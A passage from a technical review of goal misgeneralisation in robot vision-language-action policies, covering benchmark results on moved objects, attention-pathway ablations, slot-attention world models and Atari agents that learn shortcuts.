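where $x$ is the cup's position in the image and $x_0$ is its usual position. If the cup always stood at $x_0$, every value of $w$ fits the recordings perfectly. When somebody moves the cup by 20 centimetres, a policy with $w = 1$ reaches the cup, one with $w = 0$ reaches for its old place, and one with $w = 0.5$ closes its gripper halfway between them. Slight variation in training barely helps. If the cup was always within a centimetre of $x_0$, the policy with $w = 0$ was never wrong by more than a centimetre, which a gripper can often tolerate. These VLAs do not receive an explicit list of objects and positions, which might have favoured $w = 1$.

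### Moving the target

Researchers widely use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, to compare VLAs. Its test scenes closely repeat its training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) reports that the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal stay the same, and the starting positions differ too little for a person to notice.

Zhou and colleagues made a harder version of the standard tasks by changing one part of the task at a time. OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ all succeed in more than 90% of the standard tasks, but their success rates fell sharply when objects changed position. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ never did. When the researchers removed the salad dressing from a scene, the arm went to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there, it grasped the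 soup.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another harder version of LIBERO published the same month, found a milder drop. Its layout test adds unfamiliar objects to the scene or moves and turns the target. Success fell from 97.1% to 77.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, and from 94.2% to 70.4% for $\pi_0$. For several models, extra objects made little difference, but moving the target lowered success considerably. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original target.

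LIBERO-PRO tests memory for places more severely than LIBERO-Plus does. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on both. Its gripper went to the right object in 94.5% of LIBERO-Plus layout episodes, but in only 22.0% of episodes when LIBERO-PRO swapped the target with another object in the LIBERO-Object tasks, where the robot puts groceries in a basket. The distance the objects moved is probably one reason for the gap. When the researchers moved objects in LIBERO-Goal and left their old places empty, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached every target moved less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24% of those moved further.

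How often the robot fails also depends on the task. Under LIBERO-PRO's position changes, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the target 75.8% of the time in LIBERO-Goal and 90.0% in LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot always picks up a black bowl. The failure is therefore easiest to study in the grocery tasks, but they exaggerate how common it is.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies replay memorised movements without locating objects, but Chen and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ makes some use of its cameras. The arm followed a target that they shifted by 10 centimetres, but when they swapped two objects, it often went to the target's old spot. In nine further tests, they swapped two objects and then shifted them, and the arm always tracked whichever object was now near the target's old spot. The policy apparently heads for a familiar region and then adjusts to the object there.

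### Following the scene or following the instruction

Because success rates don't measure where the arm went when it failed, Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed and counted the nearest object as the one it reached for. They compared six VLAs on five of the grocery tasks, using two tests.

The first test swaps the requested object with another and keeps the instruction the same, much as Woodward switched the toys. An arm that still reaches for the old location could be reacting to the familiar scene or using a location it learned to associate with the instruction.

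The second test separates these explanations by keeping the scene and changing the request. Suppose the scene comes from a training task in which the robot fetched milk, and a can of soup is also on the table. In the soup-fetching task, the can stood somewhere else. When the researcher asks for the soup, an arm that follows the scene goes to the milk. An arm that links the instruction to a location goes to where the can stood in the soup-fetching task, and an arm that finds the object goes to the soup.

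The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each arm first closed at each place. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA ran 100 episodes per test and the others 200.

| Model | Exchange: moved object | Exchange: its old place | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's old place | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
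| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 100 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 0 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 21 | 60.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly based their actions on the scene, whatever the instruction, which Zhang and colleagues call a *scene shortcut*. The three $\pi$ models changed direction when the request changed, but usually went to where the requested object had been during training, which the researchers call an *instruction shortcut*. Someone who saw only that the arm responded to a new instruction might wrongly conclude that its goal was the named object, when its goal was actually a location that depended on the name.

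### Where the object's name points

Only $\pi_{0.5}$ ever reached the moved object in the first test, so Zhang and colleagues looked inside the models for signs that they could locate it. A VLA of this kind is a transformer, which divides each image into patches and represents every patch, word and movement as a *token*, a list of numbers. In each layer, a token takes in information from other tokens in proportion to its *attention* to them:

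$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention of token $i$ to token $j$. The network computes the query $q_i$ from token $i$ and the key $k_j$ from token $j$, and each is a list of $d$ numbers. A token's attention to everything it reads adds up to 1.

The researchers measured the attention from an object's name in the instruction to the image patches showing that object, then divided it by the average across the image. A score of 1 means that the object's patches receive no more attention than the image average. $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 6.38 over nine moved objects. When the instruction named another object in the scene, the score for the same patches fell to 1.30. The four other models scored between 0.79 and 1.50 with the correct name.

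When the researchers moved a wine bottle in one example, the share of attention from its name to its new position rose from 0% to 30% in $\pi_{0.5}$, but attention did not follow the bottle in $\pi_0$ or $\pi_0$-FAST. All three models were built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model in which attention does follow the bottle. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST lost this pattern during their general robot training, before they trained on LIBERO, while $\pi_{0.5}$ kept it.

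The same mistaken reach can therefore have different causes. There is little sign that $\pi_0$ links the name to the moved object. $\pi_{0.5}$ does link them, but its arm still usually goes to the old location. Attention alone cannot explain this, because a network may compute a location without using it to move.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

To test whether $\pi_{0.5}$ uses the location, Zhang and colleagues cut connections in the network. An instruction can affect the robot's movements through two pathways. In the *grounding pathway*, image tokens attend to the instruction, and the tokens that produce movements (movement tokens) then attend to the image tokens. In the *direct pathway*, the movement tokens attend to the instruction directly. The researchers cut a pathway by setting the relevant attention to zero in every layer, without changing the images or the instruction.

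If the arm does not use the location found through the image, cutting the grounding pathway should make no difference. If the direct pathway pulls the arm towards the training location, cutting the direct pathway should make the arm reach the object more often.

The exchange test has 200 episodes per condition. In two of the five tasks, the exchange puts the requested object where another task's target stood during training, so the arm could reach it by repeating a movement from training. The researchers exclude these cases from the count for the moved object, so it starts at 29 here rather than 42, the count reported as 21% in the earlier table.

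| Pathway cut | Moved object | Its old place | Another target's old place | Elsewhere | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |

Cutting the grounding pathway eliminated all 29 reaches to a moved object, so the location found through the image was already guiding the arm in those episodes. Cutting the direct pathway instead more than doubled the reaches, to 64, and nearly halved the returns to the old place. If we include the excluded cases, the number of episodes in which the arm reached the requested object rose from 43 to 104.

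With the objects back in their usual places, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes without its direct pathway. Both pathways lead to the same spot in a familiar scene, so ordinary training does little to favor either one, and an ordinary test cannot show which one the network relies on.

A further experiment gave the two pathways different instructions. In a task with a can of soup, the arm went to the soup's training location in 29 of 50 episodes when the direct pathway carried the normal instruction, and in 9 when it carried a request for another object, or nothing. In a task with orange juice, the researchers blocked the instruction from the image tokens and sent a request for another object through the direct pathway. The arm went to that object's training location in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when the direct pathway carried nothing. The direct pathway can therefore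 carry a memorised location, although not every instruction had this effect.

The cuts don't cleanly separate vision from memory. With both pathways cut, no instruction reached the movement tokens, yet the arm still went to one of the two familiar target places in 160 of 200 episodes, so the image alone must draw it there. Zhang and colleagues also note that in $\pi_{0.5}$ the instruction tokens attend to the image, so the direct pathway carries some visual information too.

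The same cuts affected $\pi_0$ differently. Neither cut alone produced any counted reaches to the moved object, which fits the evidence that $\pi_0$ does not locate the object by name.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

If the two pathways pull the arm in different directions, a designer could correct the movement by adjusting each pull separately. Let $v$ be the velocity that $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts at one step of flow matching. Zhang and colleagues estimate each pathway's effect by recalculating the velocity without it:

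$$v_g = v - v_{\text{no grounding}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{no direct}}.$$

They then use a corrected velocity,

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d,$$

with $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. For the grounding effect, they block only the main camera's image tokens from reading the nouns and noun phrases in the instruction.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Take movement along a line, with positive numbers leading to the moved object and negative ones to its old place. Suppose the network predicts $-2$, which becomes $-2.5$ without the grounding pathway and $-0.5$ without the direct one. The grounding effect is then $0.5$, the direct effect is $-1.5$, and the corrected velocity is

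$$-2 + 5(0.5) - (-1.5) = 2.$$

The arm now moves towards the object, although nobody has told the network where the object is.

In 500 exchange episodes across all ten grocery tasks, the unmodified model reached the target in 22.0% of episodes and completed the task in 16.6%. With the correction, it reached the target in 52.6% and completed the task in 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen $a$ and $b$ using some of the same tasks and starting positions, but on episodes that shared neither, the correction still raised the rate of reaching the target from 18.2% to 42.5%.

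The correction involved no retraining, so $\pi_{0.5}$ must already have been able to make many of the movements it normally failed to make. In the clearest case, the milk, the unmodified model reached the moved carton in none of 50 episodes and the corrected model reached it in 46. The correction did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name does not attract attention to the bottle, and it raised $\pi_0$'s reaches only from 0 to 6 in 500 episodes. The correction seems to help only when the network can already locate the object.

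Strengthening the influence of the whole instruction can make this problem worse. An earlier method, CAG, compares the network's predictions with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference. In the soup task, this lowered the number of reaches for the soup from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes, and most of the arm's first attempts landed on the butter that was now in the soup's old place.

### Object positions inside the network

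Other researchers have read an object's position from a VLA's internal activity more directly. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies MolmoBot, a VLA that runs in simulated houses. The researchers placed the target at many points on a surface, recorded the network's activity, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the target's three coordinates from that activity. In houses not used in the fitting, the formula explained 75% of the variation in the target's position ($R^2 = 0.75$), and its error along each axis was smaller than the width of the gripper.

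Recordings of real robots do not include the target's true position, so the researchers could not repeat this exact test on them. They instead used the distance to the spot where the robot eventually grasped the object, and could read this distance from MolmoBot, $\pi_{0.5}$ and a third model.

The researchers stress that a position can be readable from the network's activity without influencing the arm. Information that does affect movement can do so in an unexpected way. When they altered MolmoBot's internal record of its wrist angle, the wrist turned in the opposite direction, by about a third of a degree for each degree of alteration. The record apparently works as an estimate of the wrist's current angle, so the network corrects for the supposed error. By contrast, altering the activity that encodes the gripper command opened or closed the gripper.

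*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (Swann, Papillon and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that VLAs use a target's position. In the early layers of the models studied, the image tokens contain the layout of the scene, and the noun in the instruction identifies the object to pick up. The target's location emerges in deeper layers. Replacing the image tokens of $\pi_{0.5}$ with those from a run with a different instruction can redirect the arm to the other object. But the researchers made these changes only at the start of an attempt, when both objects were visible and the robot had not yet moved.

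An agent can therefore represent where an object is, and even use that information, while a memorised place usually determines where it goes. How far the arm's destination changes when the object moves shows how strongly the goal is attached to the object. In the grocery tasks, the goal of $\pi_{0.5}$ is attached mostly to a place and partly to the object, which corresponds to an intermediate value of $w$ in the simplified policy. Judging by the position readings alone, the goal would have seemed attached mostly to the object. Infants make a similar mistake in the A-not-B error, but they may have forgotten that the object moved, while the robot has it in view.

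### Rewards, real robots and varied layouts

Most failures in altered tasks look like goal misgeneralisation rather than a loss of skill, even though a VLA that learns from demonstrations is trained to copy movements and never receives a reward. Chen and colleagues classified 381 attempts by $\pi_{0.5}$ in such tasks. The arm followed a behaviour from training in 69% of them, did roughly what the new task required in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%.

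Training with rewards does not necessarily solve the problem either. The CoinRun agents learned from rewards and still ran past the coin. Fei and colleagues also tested RIPT-VLA, which was trained further with reinforcement learning. Its success rate in the layout test fell from 97.5% to 76.5%, almost the same drop as for OpenVLA-OFT.

Most of this evidence comes from one family of simulated tasks, which is a more serious limitation. Zhang and colleagues used a single simulated arm, and some failures on LIBERO have other causes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* that poor performance from new camera positions came mainly from a mismatch in how the network encodes images. They raised success from 48.5% to 87.1% by adjusting about 4,000 parameters, using one demonstration per task. However, that experiment changed the viewpoint and left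 the objects where they were.

Real robots show a similar attachment to the original target. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept six real scenes unchanged and asked for a different object that the robot could see and reach. They also ran tests in simulation, which included two *world-action models*, models that learn to predict future images as well as movements. The table shows the share of attempts directed at each object in simulation and the share in which the real robots picked it up.

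| Model | Setting | Original target | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Simulated | 86.5% | 13.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulated | 96.5% | 1.3% |
| FastWAM (world-action) | Simulated | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | Simulated | 96.3% | 1.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Real | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real | 90.8% | 3.3% |

Simple classifiers could accurately identify the requested object from the networks' internal activity, but the arms rarely went to it. Learning to predict images did not prevent this failure.

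The simulated result for $\pi_{0.5}$ seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found that it usually responds to the instruction by reaching for the place where the requested object stood in training. Part of the explanation may be that the grocery tasks use only two target positions. If the requested object and the original target stood in the same place in their own training tasks, an arm that reaches for the requested object's old place will pick up the original target. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which the two places differ. Jiang and colleagues' figures are therefore good evidence that the arm ignores the requested object's current position, but weaker evidence that it ignores the instruction.

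More varied training data is the most promising remedy, provided that it varies in the right ways. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings with many kinds of variation. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% with changed layouts. Chen and colleagues found that even with all the original LIBERO recordings instead of a quarter of them, success was still at least 34 percentage points lower when objects changed places or the task changed.

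They then added recordings in which the same instruction required different movements because the objects stood elsewhere. They made many of these by mirroring a scene and replaying the mirrored movement. The added recordings, together with a training rule that pairs each recording with its counterpart, raised average success after an exchange from 36% to 59%. With the same total number of demonstrations, a real robot arm succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts with objects in unfamiliar positions, up from 3.

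The network also has to be able to detect which movement the scene requires. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the grocery scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image while the correct movement changed. Success in the original scenes fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, avoided this problem.

Robots therefore memorise places largely because their training layouts are fixed, and a designer can reduce this without changing the type of network. Chen and colleagues measured the improvement by task success, so the remaining failures could come from memorised places or from poor grasps. Recording where the gripper first closes would help distinguish the two.

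## Whether object-based representations make goals follow objects

Instead of varying the training layouts, a designer can change what the policy receives. An *object-centric representation* is an internal code divided into separate parts, often called *slots*, each meant to stand for one object. If a robot's code had one slot for the cup and another for the plate, the cup's slot would change when the cup moved, and an arm guided by that slot would follow the cup. Step by step, the argument is:

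1. Each part of the agent's code stands for one object.
2. Each part stays with the same object over time.
3. The policy picks its target through that part.
4. Therefore, the agent's goal follows the object.

Any of the three premises can fail while the others hold. A slot may cover half the cup and some of the table. A slot that covers the cup in one frame may cover the plate in the next. Even with a perfect slot for the cup, a policy may still reach for the place where the cup usually is.

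### How slot attention divides an image

Many of these systems use *slot attention*, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robot policies. A vision network first divides the image into a few hundred patches, as in a VLA. Slot attention then sorts the patches into a handful of slots by repeating one update several times.

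In each round, slot $i$ produces a query $q_i$, and patch $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The share of patch $j$ that goes to slot $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_m \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $m$ runs over the slots and $d$ is the length of a query. In the ordinary attention of a VLA, the weights that one token gives to everything it reads add up to 1, so two tokens can both read the same patch closely. In slot attention, the shares of one patch across all the slots add up to 1, so a slot can gain a patch only if the others lose it. Each slot then averages the patches it has won,

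$$u_i = \frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}},$$

and a small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous contents, $s_i \leftarrow \text{GRU}(s_i, u_i)$. The original method adds one more small network to refine the result.

Suppose two patches show a cup and each have the value (2, 0), and a third shows a plate and has the value (0, 2). Slot A starts at (1, 0) and slot B at (0, 1). For simplicity, these numbers are also the keys and queries, and the example omits $\sqrt{d}$ and the recurrent network. Each cup patch scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, so slot A gets $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, of each cup patch. After averaging, slot A holds (1.87, 0.13) and slot B holds (0.43, 1.57). In the next round, slot A gets 95% of each cup patch and slot B gets 95% of the plate patch.

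The network learns without object labels. During training, a decoder has to rebuild the image, or the vision network's description of it, from the slots alone. Giving each object its own slot is often an efficient way to do this, but the training objective does not require it. Chapin and colleagues found that some of their slots covered meaningless pieces of background. In some failed attempts, a new distracting object had ended up in a slot that was already in use.

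### Carrying a slot from one frame to the next

If slot attention started afresh on every frame, the cup might be in slot 2 at one moment and slot 5 at the next. VideoSAUR, a slot model for video, therefore starts each frame from a prediction based on the previous one:

$$s^{(0)}_{i,t} = \text{pred}(s_{1,t-1}, \dots, s_{K,t-1})_i.$$

Here $s^{(0)}_{i,t}$ is slot $i$ at time $t$ before its first update, and $K$ is the number of slots. The slot that held the cup starts with a code similar to the cup's, so it is usually assigned the cup's patches again. SlotContrast, a newer model, also has a training objective that rewards each slot for matching its own next-frame version rather than those of the other slots.

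Neither method guarantees that a slot keeps representing an object that goes out of view. When the cup is behind a box, no patch shows it. The formula for $u_i$ still averages whatever small shares of other patches the slot receives, so the slot may start to represent something else.

Keeping the slots in order also affects what counts as reaching a goal, as a comparison of planning methods by Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, makes clear. Their planner works like LeWorldModel's, except that it compares the predicted slots $\hat z_i$ with the slots of the goal picture:

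$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert \hat z_i - z_{i,\text{goal}} \rVert^2.$$

If a model does not keep its slots in order, the planner has to find the pairing $\sigma$ of predicted slots and goal slots that gives the lowest cost:

$$J = \min_{\sigma}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert \hat z_i - z_{\sigma(i),\text{goal}} \rVert^2.$$

Suppose two identical blocks stand at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and the task is to swap them. If slots are compared with the goal image's slots in a fixed order, the mean squared distance to the goal starts at $(10^2 + 10^2)/2 = 100$. If the slots are instead paired to minimize that distance, it is 0 before anything moves, because the scene already looks like the goal image. The fixed order helps only if the goal image's slots are in the right order too, and a still image of two identical blocks cannot show which is which.

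### Object codes that change as the arm approaches

A slot can keep tracking the same object and still give the policy unreliable information about it. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) introduces DLPWM, a world model that describes a scene as a set of "particles". Each particle has a position, a depth, a size, a transparency and a list of visual features, so the model stores where something is separately from what it looks like. It learns this representation from pixels, without labels.

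DLPWM represented images well. In one environment, the researchers trained it on seven combinations of shape and colour and tested it on two others. Its reconstructed images of the unfamiliar objects had an error of 0.064 on a measure of visible difference, compared with 0.096 for DreamerV3, which encodes the scene as a whole. The two models predicted future images of these objects equally well.

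But when the task was to lift a cube with a robot arm, policies that used DLPWM's particles earned less reward than DreamerV3's. The particle-based policies learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps, then struggled to grasp and lift it. Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments of contact in ten episodes and found that the codes for the object's position, size and appearance began to change up to ten frames before the arm touched it, although nothing had yet happened to the object.

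The researchers suspect that these changes destabilised the policy, but they did not correct the codes to test this. They also used only two random seeds, and DreamerV3 differs from DLPWM in other ways. The arm went to the cube but failed to pick it up, which looks more like a lack of skill than a wrong goal.

As a remedy, Ferraro and colleagues propose giving the policy a running average of each code, such as

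$$\bar z_t = \lambda \bar z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,z_t,$$

alongside the current code. With $\lambda = 0.9$, an error of 5 centimetres that lasts for one frame shifts the average by only 0.5 centimetres. If the error lasts for ten frames, the average shifts by $(1 - 0.9^{10}) \times 5$, or about 3.3 centimetres. Averaging would therefore remove brief flickers, but it would let through much of a disturbance that began ten frames before contact.

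### Better slots and better plans

Nazirjonov and colleagues measured how much slot quality matters. They saved copies of SlotContrast at several stages of its training, built a world model of the same design on each copy, and measured how often a planner could solve PushT, the block-pushing task, with each model. Success rose with how well the slots separated the objects ($r = 0.96$) and how closely they fitted the objects' outlines ($r = 0.94$). Once the slots were good, further improvement made little difference.

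These correlations may overstate the importance of dividing the scene by object. The later copies had trained longer, which could have improved the information inside the slots as well as their outlines. In PushT, VideoSAUR's slots split objects apart and mixed them with the background, yet the planner still succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% with SlotContrast and about 2% with random actions. An agent can evidently pursue a goal quite well with a representation that is only loosely divided by object.

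Earlier slot-based planners made up for weak slots by taking measurements of the agent's own position as input and by training the model to predict hidden slots from the rest. With both additions and one hidden slot, VideoSAUR reached 85.3% success. SlotContrast gained almost nothing from the position measurements. When it trained without them and had to predict two hidden slots, its success fell to 34%.

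In a second environment, where a robot arm moves a cube, success levelled off early as the slots improved. Random actions succeed 48% of the time there, which leaves less room for improvement. The measures of slot quality also mostly reflect the large arm and hardly reflect the small cube, the only object the goal depends on.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent

Even with perfect slots, a policy can use the wrong object's slot to choose its target. In Pong, a video game like table tennis, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which Delfosse and colleagues found that Pong agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle to return the ball,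 whether the agents received pixels or objects.

An agent given a list of objects can still learn to follow the wrong one, because following the opponent works as well as following the ball as long as their heights match. If the opponent stops at height 20 and the ball arrives at height 80, a policy that follows the opponent moves to 20 instead of 80. The list has correct entries for both objects throughout, so the only mistake is which entry the policy uses.

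To find such shortcuts, Blüml and colleagues created HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 modifications to 33 Atari games, most of which should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. A pixel-based agent trained with PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Maps that show which parts of the image influence such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so a researcher relying on them might have concluded that the agent was following the ball.

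The researchers also tested agents that receive information about objects. Some of these use OCAtari, a tool from Delfosse's group that lists the position, size and class of each object in an Atari game. Another receives *binary masks*, images that show where the objects are but not their colours. For comparison, 128 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a modified version for 15 minutes. The table gives typical scores before and after the change.

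| Game | Change | Agent with pixels | Agent with object masks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing | Player turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | −3 → −1 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | Traffic stops | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | Enemies disappear | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

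The masks protected the agent from the colour changes because they contain no colours. In Pong, the agent with masks lost 7 points, while the agent with pixels lost 33. But it did no better than the agent with pixels when the traffic stopped in Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road. Object-based agents generally coped better than the pixel-based PPO agent, but all of them lost much of their score on most gameplay changes. SCoBots, which choose actions using decision trees over the objects' properties, were the most robust. They lost less than 30% of their score in nine of the 15 games that people also played.

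People did better on the modified version in 13 of those games, slightly worse in one, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. This is good evidence that most of the changes made the games no harder, but it doesn't show that people play these games better than the agents do. The volunteers were beginners, and in the modified Pong they lost by almost as much as the pixel-based agent.

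A lower score also does not show what an agent was pursuing. In Freeway, an agent might still be trying to cross the road but have learned to move only when it sees a car pass. Kangaroo gives clearer evidence. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to reach her joey, but the agents mostly fought the enemies. With the enemies gone, they neither scored nor reached the joey. Their goals were attached to objects, but not the ones a person would have expected, partly because the game also gives points for fighting.

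### Choosing a slot by its colour

Some designers try to help the policy find the relevant slot. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built STICA, an agent that gives each slot a relevance score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha_i$ is the attention that the policy would otherwise pay to slot $i$, and $\alpha_0$ is the attention that its action token pays to itself, the adjusted attention is

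$$\alpha'_i = \frac{p_i\,\alpha_i}{\alpha_0 + \sum_m p_m\,\alpha_m}.$$

Suppose the token initially divides its attention equally among three slots and itself. If the slots' relevance scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the first slot now receives 43% of the attention and each of the others about 5%.

The researchers tested STICA in simulated rooms full of obstacles, where the agent has to reach a green area or press a green button. It outscored DreamerV3 on average over eight tasks, 12.4 to 10.2. They then removed its components one by one in two of the tasks. A world model with slots was only marginally better than a similar one without them. Policy and value networks that process each slot separately improved performance noticeably, and the relevance scores improved it substantially. Without the relevance scores, both networks spread their attention over many objects instead of concentrating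 on the target.

STICA learns the relevance scores while learning to earn reward, so an object that merely accompanies the target could receive a high score. In Pong, the opponent's paddle might well get one. Nishimoto and Matsubara call their agent "causality-aware", but they say they mean dependence between parts of the code, not causal inference.

The green target raises a deeper problem for the four-step argument. A policy could give a high score to whichever slot contains something green. It would choose its target through a slot, but its goal would be attached to a colour. The same could happen in the test where the yellow line turns red and a yellow ball rolls in. With perfect slots, the code would contain "red line in corner B" and "yellow ball in corner C", and a policy that had learned to look for yellow would pick the ball's slot. All three premises would be true, but the goal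 would not follow the line.

The argument needs a stronger third premise to reach its conclusion, namely that the policy settles on one slot and keeps following it even if the slot's contents change. STICA's policy cannot do this because it receives only the current slots, in no fixed order, so it has to choose its target again at every step from what the slots contain. If it chooses by shape or function instead of colour, its goal may follow a kind of object, but it cannot follow one particular object among identical copies.

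### Scrambling a robot's object list

The best evidence that a policy can pick its target through an object-based representation comes from *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026), which trained a small robot policy of the same name on the LIBERO tasks. A perception network gives the policy the class, position and orientation of each object it finds in the main camera's image, with a typical position error of less than 3 millimetres. The policy also receives a code for what the wrist camera shows, short summaries of the main image and the instruction, and the state of the robot. The policy was trained on about 133,000 computer-generated recordings in which nearly every object had been moved to a new position.

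Singh and Kanjilal then gave each object in the policy's input list the position and orientation of the next one, leaving the object classes, the camera images and the scene itself unchanged. In the swapped layouts, taken from LIBERO-PRO, objects had also physically traded places. The table shows how often the robot succeeded at putting groceries in a basket, over 200 episodes in each case.

| Input to the policy | Original layouts | Swapped layouts |
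|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| No object list | 96.5% | 69% |
| No wrist-camera code | 94% | 78% |
| Positions in the list scrambled | 21.5% | 3% |

In the original layouts, a memorised movement would have worked. The robot still failed most of the time, so its movements must depend on the positions in the list. This is stronger evidence than reading an object's position from a network's activity. But Singh and Kanjilal recorded only whether the robot succeeded, not where the gripper first closed. If the scrambled list included the basket, as it probably did, the robot may sometimes have picked up the right item and carried it to the wrong place.

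RageVLA was also much less sensitive to the target's position than $\pi_{0.5}$, an ordinary VLA. With the target moved 28 centimetres along one axis of the table, RageVLA succeeded 86.5% of the time and $\pi_{0.5}$ 10.5%. Along the other axis, the figures were 49.5% and 7%.

Without the object list, RageVLA still succeeded in 69% of the swapped layouts, compared with 19.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$ in the same tests, so the list does not explain all of the improvement. The varied training data probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, since Chen and colleagues improved an ordinary VLA by varying its layouts without giving it a list. Singh and Kanjilal did not train a policy with only one of the two changes, so they cannot say how much each contributes. They argue that each needs the other. If the cup stands in the same place in every recording, its entry in the list never changes, and the policy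 can fit the recordings without using it.

RageVLA does not represent persistent objects either. The perception network learned its classes from labels in the simulator, and the policy receives no history, so the policy could not track one carton of milk among identical ones. The policy's goal follows a kind of object, and only while the perception network recognises that kind. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary colours or textures in training, and success on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 95% to 45% when the objects looked different.

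### Built-in objects or broad pretraining

A designer can also give a policy a better description of the scene by using a vision network trained on a large and varied collection of images, without dividing the network's output into slots.

The best argument for adding slots is a comparison by Chapin and colleagues that uses the same pretrained vision network, DINOv2, with and without them. The version with slots, DINOSAUR, adds slot attention on top of DINOv2. The researchers trained the same type of robot policy on each. In familiar simulated scenes, the policies succeeded 73% of the time with slots and 71% without. When the researchers added distracting objects or changed the textures or lighting, success averaged 46% with slots and 18% without. On a real robot arm, the corresponding figures were 27% and 1%. Since both policies started from DINOv2's features, pretraining alone cannot explain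 the difference.

VideoSAUR did even better on the real robot after the researchers trained its slots on 188,000 robot recordings. It succeeded 44% of the time under the changed conditions, compared with 28% for Theia, the best model without slots. However, Theia was not trained on robot recordings, and it beat every slot model when the only change was added distracting objects.

DINO-WM, a world model that plans with DINOv2's patch features and has no slots, is the best evidence for relying on pretraining. Nazirjonov and colleagues compared it with their slot-based model and with LeWorldModel, which learns its representation from scratch. When they changed the colours of objects in PushT, the slot-based model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's success rate fell only moderately, and LeWorldModel's collapsed. In the environment with the arm and the cube, the slot-based model and DINO-WM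 both stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. The slot-based model also used a newer version of the pretrained network, which may account for some of its lead in PushT. None of the models handled changes to the shape of an object in PushT, which also change how the block moves when the disc pushes it.

DINO-WM does not need to identify objects, because its planner compares each patch of the predicted image with the patch at the same position in the goal picture:

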